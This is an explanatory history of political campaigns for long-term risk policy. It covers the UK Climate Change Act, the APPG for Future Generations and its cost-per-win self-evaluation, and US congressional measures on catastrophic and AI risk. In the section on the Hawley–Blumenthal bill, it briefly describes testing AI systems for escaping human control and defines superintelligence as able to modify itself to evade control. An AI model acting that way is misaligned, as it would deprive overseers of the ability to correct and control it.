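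The Stern review, the economist Nicholas Stern's report for the government on the costs of climate change, is a weaker explanation. The Centre for Public Impact's *Green legislation* says the government based its draft bill on Stern's recommendations. But the review came out on 30 October 2006, more than two weeks after Miliband had promised to legislate, so its publication did not change ministers' minds. They may have known its conclusions in advance, and the review probably made the bill easier to defend on economic grounds.

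Miliband mattered more once the government had agreed. He was ambitious, a possible rival to Brown for the Labour leadership, and an official remembered him as "very keen to get things done and done quickly". He hired Worthington, the bill's main author, into government. Carter and Jacobs, in *Explaining Radical Policy Change*, give ministers more of the credit as policy entrepreneurs. Michael Jacobs had been Brown's environment adviser, so each of the two main studies has a co-author from the side it favours.

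Irene Lorenzoni and David Benson, of the University of East Anglia, examined the Act's origins in a 2014 article, using Kingdon's theory and an analysis of how people argued about the subject. According to the summary in Manchester Climate Monthly's *Looting the Ivory Tower* (2016), they credit social movements, promoters of ideas and politicians. That explanation fits the evidence better than one crediting a single person or group, but it doesn't show which of the three were necessary.

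Experience in other countries shows that a good campaign was not enough without party leaders competing to adopt its proposal. From 2008 Friends of the Earth groups in seven European countries ran versions of the British campaign, and the Foreign Office helped to fund seminars about the British law. In Hungary more than 400 civil society groups supported a climate bill, but the government withdrew it just before the 2010 election. The financial crisis had made climate change a lower priority, and pressure on individual members worked badly where parties used candidate lists. Several countries later passed climate laws, but Carter and Childs do not claim that the campaigns caused them.

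### How the consensus broke down

Friends of the Earth did not keep its coalition mobilised after 2008. Staff who had given up their own projects for the Big Ask wanted the resources back, and the charity moved on to rainforests, food and later bees. Some campaigners had argued that it should help put the Act into practice instead. *The Political Sustainability of the 2008 Climate Change Act* (Lockwood, January 2013) warned that the Act "remains at risk". It found that the Act had won some support among businesses, but not enough to protect it from conflict between the parties.

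The Act survived the change from Labour to Conservative-led government in 2010. In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government raised the target to net zero, meaning that by 2050 the UK would remove as much greenhouse gas as it emitted. In 2021 a small committee of MPs considered the sixth carbon budget, but the full Commons never debated it.

Some Conservative MPs began to organise against the policy in the same year. Craig Mackinlay and Steve Baker led the Net Zero Scrutiny Group, whose backbench members attacked the policy's cost to households. Energy prices then rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so it is hard to say how much the group itself changed the party's position.

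In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party won the next election. Claire Coutinho, energy secretary in the previous government, made the economic case at the party conference, saying that Britain had the highest industrial electricity prices in the world and that closing factories only moved their emissions abroad (speech reprinted in Bradley, *The Wages of Climate Hysteria*). Ward (2025) disputed Badenoch's account of the law in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. Coutinho's argument about prices is partly separate from the question of repeal, because a government could change how it pays for wind farms without abolishing carbon budgets.

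The parties divided openly over the seventh carbon budget, which Miliband (2026), again energy secretary, set at 87 per cent below 1990 levels. On 23 June 2026 the Lords voted by 61 to 60 to express regret about its effect on energy prices and industry, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). The Commons approved it the next day by 329 to 93, counting the names listed in TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026), though CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042* gives 94 votes against.

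| Party | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 264 | 0 |
| Liberal Democrat | 50 | 0 |
| Green | 5 | 0 |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 0 |
| Scottish National Party | 3 | 0 |
| Conservative | 0 | 85 |
| Reform UK | 0 | 6 |
| Democratic Unionist Party | 0 | 1 |
| Independent | 3 | 1 |

At least four of the MPs who voted against the budget had signed EDM 178 as Conservatives: Desmond Swayne, Graham Stuart, Jeremy Wright and Andrew Rosindell, who now sits for Reform UK.

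The Conservative position hardened during the rest of the year. In July Badenoch said she would exclude candidates who supported net zero policies (Barber, *Kemi Badenoch criticised for vowing to purge former Tory MPs*, 2026). The Conservative MP Andrew Bowie was due to propose repealing the Act on 2 September in a ten-minute-rule motion, which lets a backbencher make a short speech asking permission to introduce a bill (UK Parliament, *Ten Minute Rule Motion*, 2026). The party dropped the plan the night before. Pippa Heylings, a Liberal Democrat MP who defends the Act, suggests in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy* that this may have been because Bowie had just become shadow energy secretary and was no longer a backbencher.

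The withdrawal did not signal a change of policy. *Kemi Badenoch is a climate denier* (Bright, 2026) reports that by December anyone who wanted to stand for the Conservatives had to promise to scrap the 2050 target. Lynch's *Reform vows to scrap 25 EU laws* reports that Reform UK has promised to repeal a "net-zero order" and other rules kept from EU membership, though that pledge did not name the Act. The Act was still in force at the end of 2026.

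The law has outlasted the agreement that produced it because opponents need a majority to repeal it. The independent committee and the regular votes on carbon budgets also oblige ministers to return to the subject when public interest has faded. But the votes also give opponents an opportunity to organise.

The campaign's method probably made the consensus wide and fragile. MPs could sign a motion for lower emissions without saying who would pay or which power stations to build, and Carter and Childs count this among the campaign's strengths. Those arguments came later, when heating, transport and electricity bills were at stake. Competition between the parties could also either strengthen or weaken support for climate action. In 2006 Labour feared being the only party against a climate law, but by 2026 the Conservatives had a rival on the right that also opposed net zero.

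Friends of the Earth was still lobbying MPs before the 2026 vote, and its briefing on the seventh carbon budget listed Childs as the contact. Labour's 403 MPs can block repeal until the next general election, which is due by August 2029.

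## A UK parliamentary group for future generations, 2017–2025

In 2017 some Cambridge students set up the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations to get British legislators to consider anything that might ruin the distant future, including pandemics and artificial intelligence. This was a much broader aim than that of Friends of the Earth, which had campaigned about one hazard and asked for one law. The group's staff later published unusually frank accounts of what it cost and what they thought it had achieved.

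### From a research paper to a parliamentary group

Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan belonged to a student society that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge University, had helped to create. They studied how different countries gave people not yet born a voice in politics. *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (2024), a later printing of that research, compared six institutions and found that the most powerful ones tended to be short-lived.

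Israel's parliament created a commission in 2001 that could in effect veto bills, and let it lapse after the first commissioner's term. Hungary created a commissioner's office in 2008, which took on more than 200 substantive environmental cases a year until a new government merged the post with others and cut its powers and budget. Finland's Committee for the Future had operated since 1993, with 17 members of parliament and little formal power.

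The students concluded that a British institution should start weak, although six cases can't establish a rule and cost also counted against the Israeli commission. They recommended starting with an APPG because it needed only ten interested parliamentarians. In the longer term, they wanted a joint committee of both Houses to check every government bill. They admitted that an institution weak enough for politicians to tolerate might be too weak to protect future generations.

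According to *A little bit of funding goes a long way* (Hilton 2021), Jones and another student, Tildy Stokes, founded the group in autumn 2017. CSER provided the first secretariat. The founding meeting elected two Labour MPs, Daniel Zeichner as chair and Bambos Charalambous as vice-chair. The other officers were the Conservative MP Cheryl Gillan and Martin Rees, a crossbench (non-party) peer. Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a co-founder of CSER, gave the group a famous and experienced advocate in the Lords.

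The organisers worried mostly about extinction but named the group after future generations, a more familiar concern. In its announcement, CSER hoped for better discussions about "future generations, and hence existential risk". FDSD's *All parties for tomorrow* (2018) dates the public launch to January 2018. Angus Hanton, a co-founder of the Intergenerational Foundation, was in the audience at the Commons and noticed that the Cambridge organisers' background was "very much" in existential threats.

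Jones and her colleagues had observed that British politicians on both sides already talked about duties to later generations, especially when they argued about public debt. The group's name therefore let MPs join without having to explain an interest in human extinction. Hanton noticed that nobody at the launch mentioned housing or pensions, where the interests of old and young voters conflict. One speaker, the Cambridge political scientist David Runciman, thought looking for consensus was a mistake, because the most important decisions are always contentious.

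### Staff, members and money

Students and volunteers ran the group until March 2019, when it had 23 members and few parliamentarians came to its events. Two paid organisers then took over. Sam Hilton was a former civil servant involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and Caroline Baylon had worked on defence and foresight. The next 15 months cost £38,000, which paid for about one full-time post, according to Hilton's *APPG on Future Generations impact report*, published online under the name weeatquince (2020). Membership rose to 75, and more than 50 parliamentarians attended the annual meeting in February 2020, up from eight the year before.

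Natasha Brian and Hilton reported that the group cost £63,500 from June 2020 to June 2021 and had the equivalent of 1.7 full-time staff. Hilton worked four days a week until the end of 2020, at a rate of £35,000 a year, and Brian worked full-time for £32,000. Baylon received £10,700 for the year. Brian and Hilton estimated that campaigns took 35 per cent of staff time, research 25 per cent, events and recruitment together 20 per cent, and administration and networking the rest.

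The group had 108 members by June 2021. The party breakdown, which adds up to 107, lists 38 Labour members, 29 Conservatives, 19 crossbenchers, two unaffiliated members, a bishop and members of five smaller parties. The Conservatives had a large majority in the Commons at the time, and the group had too few allies among them to pass its bill. The staff considered only seven MPs highly engaged.

The group's early funders were the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $250,000, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $60,000, according to EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*. In early 2021 Hilton failed to raise enough money to expand, took another job and cut his work for the group to about a day a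 week.

### Lord Bird's bill and the Welsh Act

The group campaigned mainly for a law that its co-chair, John Bird, had proposed. Bird, a crossbench peer, founded the *Big Issue*, a magazine sold by homeless people, and his staff there did much of the campaigning. He modelled the law on the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, which gave 44 Welsh public bodies duties on sustainable development and wellbeing. Since February 2016, a commissioner has advised those bodies, reviewed their work and made recommendations that they must generally follow.

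Jones and her colleagues attributed the Welsh law partly to cross-party support in the Welsh assembly and Welsh politicians' wish to be different from England. The British government had also abolished its own Sustainable Development Commission, which showed how easily ministers could remove a body not established by law. But they saw no sign that the Welsh commissioner was considering catastrophic or existential risks, so copying the Act would not by itself make Parliament consider them.

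The version of Bird's bill before the Lords in 2020 would have:

- required the government to measure and report progress towards a set of wellbeing goals;
- required an assessment of how any change in tax, spending or policy would affect future generations;
- created a UK commissioner and a joint parliamentary committee for future generations;
- required public bodies to consider the goals when buying goods and services, and certain companies to report on their own effects.

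Before the December 2019 election, 350 candidates pledged to support a future generations bill, and 70 of them became MPs. They included Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn, as Charalambous wrote in PoliticsHome's *We must look to the long-term*. On 13 March 2020, 20 peers spoke for the bill in the Lords. The government replied that it could not support the bill as it stood, although the prime minister had signed the pledge. The Green MP Caroline Lucas introduced a version in the Commons on 24 March, the day after Johnson announced the first Covid lockdown. She argued that Britain had to work harder to predict "the existential risks we face", according to the APPG on Limits to Growth.

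The campaign continued through the pandemic, and in January 2021, 66 MPs from eight parties held five-minute online meetings with young supporters of the bill. The secretariat then helped to redraft the bill to appeal to Conservatives. Bird's new bill came first in the Lords ballot that May, and the Conservative MP Simon Fell took up a version in the Commons in June. Wera Hobhouse, a Liberal Democrat officer of the group, told the Commons that such a law would make each new government publish a risk assessment looking 25 years ahead. Such an assessment would have dealt with catastrophic risk more directly than the Welsh Act does. But the secretariat had drafted words for Hobhouse's speech, so the speech is poor evidence that interest in the subject was spreading.

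Only three peers spoke against the new bill in the Lords debate, but the Attorney General's office, replying to a letter from the group's members, suggested that existing arrangements were sufficient. No version became law, so the bill got no further than the fourth step on the outcome scale, text tabled. The secretariat had spent about a quarter of its time on the bill in each of the two reporting periods, and Brian and Hilton concluded that the group might do better to focus less on the bill in its current form.

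### The Lords committee on risk planning

The group's other main result needed much less work. Each year the House of Lords sets up a few special inquiry committees, each spending about a year on one subject. In April 2020 the Liaison Committee, which recommends the subjects, paused the usual process and created a committee on Covid-19, a peer recalled in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 13th January 2021* (2021). By July the Liaison Committee was considering proposals again.

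Rees made his case to the House of Lords Liaison Committee on 13 July (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2020). He pointed out that the government had said in the national risk register, its public list of threats, that a new virus might cause up to 100 deaths. He proposed treating prevention like insurance. If ministers multiplied the likelihood of each catastrophe by the damage it would do, he said, they would find it worth spending billions or tens of billions of pounds on prevention. He called current spending "peanuts in comparison". He wanted an inquiry into the register, international cooperation, and the discount rate in the Treasury's Green Book, which determines how much less a future benefit counts than a present one. He said 21 peers had expressed interest.

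The members mainly worried about duplication. Earl Howe, a Conservative, noted that another committee was already examining biosecurity and asked Rees to leave Covid out. Rees agreed. Labour's Baroness Hayter asked whether the inquiry would cover threats to democracy, such as an American president who undermined faith in government. Rees thought that was too much for one year.

The committee heard three proposals that morning. It recommended Rees's and one on sport, but not the third, on net zero, and asked the House to agree to its recommendations on 29 July, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 29th July 2020* (2020).

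Hilton claimed this as a success for the group, working with Rees and 16 other members, and wrote that nobody else had been calling for such an inquiry. The claim is fair in that Rees was an officer of the group, but the paid staff's contribution is less clear. In the debate on 29 July the Liaison Committee credited the proposal to Rees, who did not mention the group in his oral evidence. He was eminent enough to have made the request without a secretariat, and the pandemic was already a strong argument for an inquiry. The staff's campaign may have given him the idea or won over some of the interested peers, but the parliamentary record doesn't show whether it did.

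The Lords appointed the Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee on 15 October 2020, with a remit limited to "disruptive national hazards" (UK Parliament's *Lords Committee to consider hazardous risks to the United Kingdom* (2020)). The Conservative Lord Arbuthnot chaired it. Its witnesses included Piers Millett of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risks, so the committee gave specialists in the subject a more authoritative hearing than an APPG could have.

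The committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* on 3 December 2021. According to Research Professional News' *Lords committee says UK should become better at anticipating*, the committee concluded that Covid had exposed a risk-management system "deficient and too inflexible to provide the protection the nation needs". It also wanted the government to give the public a brochure on preparing for emergencies. In UK Parliament's *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*, Arbuthnot compared the official estimate of up to 100 deaths with the more than 140,000 people who had died. Rees had used the same estimate in his pitch, which suggests that the committee still followed his reasoning at the end, though anyone could have found the figure in the register.

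The committee ceased to exist the day it reported. Its members could still ask questions in the House, but they no longer had staff or the power to call for evidence.

### How the group counted its wins

Brian and Hilton claimed that the group achieved one "key policy win" for roughly every £35,000 it spent. Over both reporting periods, it spent £101,500 and the staff counted three wins, or about £34,000 each: the Lords committee, a Scottish promise to legislate for future generations, and a British government promise to review how it assessed risks.

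The staff's ideal measure of success was a concrete change in law, government guidance or institutions. The three wins were a temporary committee and two promises, none of which changed the law. The £35,000 therefore paid for scrutiny or a commitment, the third or fifth step on the outcome scale. The staff kept weaker signs of progress separate, such as press coverage and how often MPs used the phrase "future generations". They admitted meeting only 59 per cent of their targets, against a goal of 80 per cent.

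They gave each of the two wins from 2020–21 three scores:

- impact, rated low, medium or high, for how far the change advanced the group's long-term aims;
- attribution, the group's percentage share of all the useful work that outside organisations did to bring the change about;
- counterfactual, the percentage likelihood that the change would not have happened without the group.

Attribution scores for one change must add up to 100 per cent across all the organisations involved, but counterfactual scores don't have to. If ten organisations each did something essential, each could claim 100 per cent, and a donor who added up those claims would count the same result ten times.

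The Scottish win began with Philippa Whitford, a Scottish National Party (SNP) MP and an officer of the group. The secretariat helped her draft a resolution, which the SNP conference passed in November 2020. In its 2021 election manifesto, the party then promised a law requiring public bodies to consider the long-term consequences of their decisions. Brian and Hilton scored the group at 95 per cent for both attribution and counterfactual impact. Those scores look too high, because charities were already pressing for a law on sustainable development, and their preferred phrase replaced "future generations" in the bill's title. Brian and Hilton themselves said that the Welsh commissioner's support had been very useful.

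They were more cautious about the promised review of risk assessment, scoring it 85 per cent for attribution and 67 per cent for counterfactual impact. Hilton and Baylon had written a paper on risk management, with forewords by a Conservative and a Labour MP. In November 2020 Cabinet Office staff emailed the secretariat to say they would review their methods. The government made this commitment public in March 2021, in its Integrated Review of security and foreign policy, and the deputy national security adviser wrote to thank Hilton for contributing. The letter is better evidence of influence than a membership list, although officials also write such letters out of politeness. Brian and Hilton thought the change had come so easily that the paper might have matched plans the government already had, which is quite likely after Covid.

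The cost-per-win figure is also too low. Hilton estimated that the first period would have cost about £80,000 if he and Baylon had been paid what they could have earned elsewhere. That change alone raises the average to about £48,000. The total also leaves out the time given by CSER, Bird's office and the parliamentarians. The first report covered the period up to May 2020 but included the Lords committee, which the Liaison Committee did not recommend until July. Hilton disclosed that the approval had come just as he was finishing the report.

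### Looking for outside evidence

Nearly all the evaluation of the group comes from people who worked for it. The charity adviser Founders Pledge recommended it to donors, but its *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* lists much the same achievements as the staff's own reports. It also says that 32 parliamentarians, as well as civil servants, attended the launch of the risk paper, whereas Brian and Hilton count 23 MPs and peers and nine officials, or 32 people in all. Giving What We Can's *APPG for Future Generations* says that the organisation based its own recommendation on the Founders Pledge evaluation, so the two recommendations add little independent evidence.

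The secretariat also surveyed people it had worked with, and everyone who replied said the group had helped them. The published percentages suggest that only about eleven people replied. Satisfied people were probably more likely to reply, and even a larger survey of the group's contacts could not show whether it had changed policy.

Parliamentary records are more useful. They show that Rees proposed the committee, that peers were interested and that the committee reported, but not how much of this the secretariat caused. No outsider seems to have interviewed the ministers and officials who made the decisions, which would be the obvious way to find out.

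### What had lasted by December 2025

Hilton himself made the most critical assessment. He wrote *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, again as weeatquince (2025), to examine what had become of the claimed wins after about five years. He now scored the Lords committee and the review of risk assessment together, and lowered most of the figures.

| Claimed win | Score in 2021 | Score in 2025 |
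|---|---|---|
| Scottish plans for future generations | Medium impact; attribution 95%; counterfactual 95% | Low impact; attribution 45%; counterfactual 95% |
| UK review of risk assessment (with the Lords committee in 2025) | High impact; attribution 85%; counterfactual 67% | Medium impact, with a question mark; attribution 50%; counterfactual 67% |

According to Hilton, the government responded positively to many of the Lords committee's suggestions and improved most clearly in how it identifies risks. The public register had become more detailed. Officials also seemed to look at some risks over five years instead of two, and to rely less on a "reasonable worst case", a single bad but plausible version of each hazard. The group's paper had raised both points. But the register still left out AI risk, which other government documents covered, and very unlikely disasters such as a supervolcano.

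Hilton saw less progress on accountability. The Cabinet Office had appointed a head of resilience, but without statutory powers. In 2023 the government promised to let outside experts challenge its risk assessments, but he found no sign that it had done so. The next government made a similar promise in July 2025. There was no public change to the spending rules, although the Treasury's discount rate was one of the few specific subjects Rees had named in 2020. Hilton noted that much of this work is secret, so he may have missed some improvements.

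Scotland had done less. Respondents to a Scottish government consultation in 2023 disagreed about whether the country needed a commissioner. The Labour member Sarah Boyack introduced her own bill, which Hilton did not expect to pass before the 2026 Scottish election. He halved the group's share of the credit because other organisations had kept up the pressure since 2021. But he left the counterfactual score at 95 per cent, which is hard to justify when so many others wanted the same thing.

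Hilton was proud of the results but would now campaign for policies on particular risks, because general changes to how a government works can be extremely slow. He concluded that a promise from ministers needs years of follow-up. The group had done little of this itself, but other organisations, including the think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, had kept pressing the government to adopt the recommendations. He criticised effective altruist groups for reporting meetings and press mentions as if they were impact, and urged organisations to check their claims again after five and ten years.

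### How the group wound down

The group depended on very few people. Brian resigned in March 2022, and Baylon became its only full-time organiser late that year. Its work moved towards her subjects, defence and scenario planning, and it helped Ukrainian legislators who had formed a cross-party group on strategic foresight. Hilton later thought he should have warned donors more clearly about this change, because for a while some may have been funding work they had not meant to support.

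In early 2024 Baylon went to the United States to care for her family, and there was no money to hire a replacement. The group came off the register in March, the month of the deadline for complying with the new APPG rules, but Hilton attributes its closure to the loss of its secretariat. The group never published its inquiry into long-term policymaking, for which it had interviewed former ministers and heads of the civil service. The inquiry had taken about a fifth of staff time in the first reporting period.

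Baylon began rebuilding the group in mid-2025. That November it registered again, with new officers, and resumed events. Hilton had left the project by the time he published his review, and Baylon was still looking for funding.

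## Catastrophic risk and AI in the US Congress, 2022–2025

In December 2022, a year after the House of Lords committee reported on extreme risks, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the American government to assess threats up to and including human extinction. The act had only four sponsors. Over the next three years, senators from both parties proposed much stronger measures on AI. Congress passed some modest AI measures as part of defence bills, but it never voted on the bills that would have let officials keep a dangerous AI system off the market.

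### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Republican Rob Portman of Ohio and Democrat Gary Peters of Michigan introduced the bill on 23 June 2022. Peters chaired the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and Portman was its senior Republican, so they could be sure the bill would get a hearing. In the committee's announcement, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared for Catastrophic*, Portman said Covid had shown that the country was unprepared for deadly risks, and gave "runaway uses of emerging technology like artificial intelligence" as an example.

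The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 3 August with ten senators present, according to its written report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). Two of the ten, Mitt Romney and Josh Hawley, later wrote bills on AI. John Cornyn, a Republican, and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, became cosponsors three days after the vote. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* argued for the bill from outside Congress, but nobody ran a mass campaign like the one for a nuclear freeze.

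The law gives the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The text in U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* requires:

- a report to Congress within a year, and another every ten years, with expert estimates of the likelihood and consequences of a global catastrophe over the next 30 years;
- a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe, on the assumption that infrastructure has failed, state governments have largely stopped working and the armed forces cannot help much;
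- a national exercise to test the strategy within a year of its completion;
- a report on the exercise, and recommendations on what else the country should do to prepare.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, so a permanent collapse of civilization that left survivors would count only as a global catastrophic risk.

### How four sponsors were enough

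The committee filed its report on 13 December 2022, when the session was almost over. The separate bill died in the Senate (LegiScan, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, 2022). But congressional negotiators had put a version of it into the annual defence authorisation act, which became law on 23 December.

Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for more than six decades, and its members expect to pass the next one. A separate bill needs floor time in both chambers. In the Senate, a single objection can prevent quick passage, and overcoming it may take several days and 60 votes. Leaders rarely give a minor bill that much time, however many cosponsors it has. A provision in the defence act needs no separate floor time, but its supporters have to persuade the few people who negotiate the final text. Those negotiators usually consult the senior members of the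 committee that handles the subject, who for this bill included Peters and Portman.

Two well-placed sponsors and no determined opponent helped more here than fifty ordinary supporters would have. A long list of sponsors can still help, because negotiators take it as a sign that a provision is unlikely to cause trouble. Portman was also about to retire, so he had reason to accept whatever he could get that month.

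The negotiators cut a good deal from the committee's version. That version would have created an apparently permanent body of senior officials from across the government, co-chaired by a representative of the president, and required a report on whether the government could keep functioning through each kind of catastrophe. The final law contains neither provision. It requires the Secretary to coordinate with other departments but provides no other new authority and no money.

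### What the assessment found

The Department of Homeland Security commissioned the assessment from a research centre that the non-profit RAND runs for it. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers the six hazards that the law names as examples, with AI as the emerging technology. RAND announced the publication in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), on 31 October 2024, about ten months after the legal deadline for the report to Congress.

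| Hazard | Likelihood | Expected change in risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | An object about 3 km wide, enough for global devastation, hits roughly every 10 million years | Steady or falling |
| Supervolcano | One of the largest eruptions roughly every 15,000 years | Steady or falling |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century range from negligible to more than 80% | Rising |
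| Climate change | Less than 1% chance of warming above 4°C | Rising |
| Pandemic | Natural pandemics will become more common; little evidence on engineered ones | Rising |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Apparently rising, but by an unknown amount |

Congress had asked for a single estimate of the total risk but did not get one, because Willis and colleagues chose not to focus on probabilities. Their choice is defensible. Geologists can estimate the likelihood of an eruption by counting past ones, but a probability of nuclear war that could be anywhere between zero and 80 per cent is not much use to a planner.

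On AI, the assessment found little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling. It still listed pausing development until safety protocols exist as one possible way to reduce the risk. Its general recommendations were more cautious. It advised governments to write plans for a hazard once the evidence is good enough and to fund research where it isn't. For AI, this mostly meant funding research.

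The assessment is the clearest sign that officials acted on the law. It is much harder to tell whether they completed the strategy or held the exercise. FEMA, which was supposed to lead the exercise, has had an uncertain future since January 2025, when President Trump set up a council to review it. The Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* describes continuing concerns in Congress about what the agency should do. The law therefore reached the sixth step on the outcome scale (law enacted) and part of the seventh.

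### AI and the decision to launch nuclear weapons

In April 2023, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, all Democrats, and Representative Ken Buck, a Republican, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have banned federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a person involved in every launch decision, but the sponsors wanted a law because a later administration could drop that policy without asking Congress.

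The bill did not pass. Instead, the defence authorisation act of December 2024 declared it American policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The declaration gives officials a statute to cite, but it lacks the bill's ban on spending.

It is unclear how much credit the sponsors deserve for the law. They had made the subject familiar, and the law adopted their general aim, but hardly anyone in government opposed that aim. The Pentagon already agreed with it, and in November 2024 President Biden and President Xi of China had jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

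### The Senate forums and Romney's licensing plan

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 drew senators' attention to AI. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, organised nine private "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023 with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman attended the first. When Schumer asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, everyone raised a hand. Josh Hawley, a Republican, refused to attend, objecting that senators were letting the companies advise them in private.

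One of the last forums was about "doomsday scenarios", an unusual subject for a meeting convened by a Senate majority leader. The organisers' roadmap of May 2024 proposed $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and left most regulation to the committees. There was still no agreement on what government should do, although there was agreement that it should act.

Romney's group was more specific. In April 2024 Romney and Jerry Moran, both Republicans, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King sent Schumer's group a framework for the most extreme risks. They were concerned with AI that could help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. It covered only very large models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and proposed oversight at three points:

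1. Companies selling large quantities of advanced chips would check who their customers were and report the sales.
2. Developers would notify the government before training a model above the threshold and would have to protect it from theft.
3. Developers would need a licence to release it.

The framework left open whether an existing department or a new agency should do this. The four senators, joined by Hassan, chose a new office in the Commerce Department when they introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act in December 2024. Congress had about two weeks left, so the bill had no chance of passing. Romney then retired, and no Republican of similar standing took up the bill. Like Portman, he had found a bipartisan group late in his career. But Romney wanted a regulator that could refuse a company permission to sell its product, and he had no defence act to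 attach the bill to.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had been working together on AI for two years when they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. It would give the Energy Department, which already handles nuclear secrets, 90 days to set up a testing programme for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over information about their systems on request. Anyone who released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

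Officials would test how likely each system was to escape human control or help an enemy. Within about a year, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the test results. The bill requires the department to consider what the government could do, including nationalisation, if superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

The bill defines an artificial superintelligence as a system that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, can match or exceed human performance in most domains, and could modify itself in ways that evade human control. A system that only matched human performance could therefore qualify if it met the other two conditions.

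Supporters could say that the bill would give Congress evidence before it decides on permanent rules. A developer could answer that compulsory testing before release already works much like a licence whose rules have not been written. Both descriptions are accurate, which may be why the bill's modest title did little to reassure the industry. Two sponsors introduced the bill, and the committee had not voted on it by the end of 2025. A wider push for votes on AI risk came in September 2026.

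The defence authorisation act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April 2026. The committee was to study where the technology was going, including artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people at most intellectual work), and how to manage the risks. It covered only military use and had no power over companies.

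| Measure | Main sponsors by party | Position at the end of 2025 | Step on the outcome scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | 2 Republicans, 2 Democrats | Enacted in December 2022 | Law enacted, partly carried out |
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act | 3 Democrats, 1 Republican | Not passed; policy statement enacted in December 2024 | Text tabled; weaker version enacted |
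| Senate AI forums | 2 Democrats, 2 Republicans | Nine meetings and a roadmap | Scrutiny, mostly in private |
| Romney's bill | 2 Republicans, 2 Democrats, 1 independent | Died in January 2025 | Text tabled |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | In committee | Text tabled |
| Pentagon steering committee on AI | Part of the defence act | Enacted in December 2025 | Law enacted |

### Ninety-nine votes against a ban on state AI laws

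By 2025 the states were doing most of the regulating of AI. According to StateScoop, they had drafted hundreds of AI bills on privacy, health care, elections and jobs. House Republicans responded by adding a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed in May. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the ban was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Trump's technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, also wanted it.

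The tax bill was a reconciliation bill, a type of budget measure that can pass the Senate with a simple majority. Everything in such a bill must affect federal spending or revenue, so Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal grants for internet access. This created new opponents, because some Republicans who thought their states had good AI laws now also feared losing popular grants (Axios, *Senate strips AI moratorium*, 2025).

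The opponents outside the Senate had little in common. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, formerly Trump's press secretary, led a majority of Republican governors in a letter against the ban, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also asked senators to remove it. More than 260 state legislators wrote to Congress opposing the ban, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill*. Privacy groups lobbied against it.

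Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that the ban would override state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. She agreed a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened it to five years and exempted some of those laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. The deal lasted about a day before she submitted an amendment on 30 June to remove the ban altogether, with the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey.

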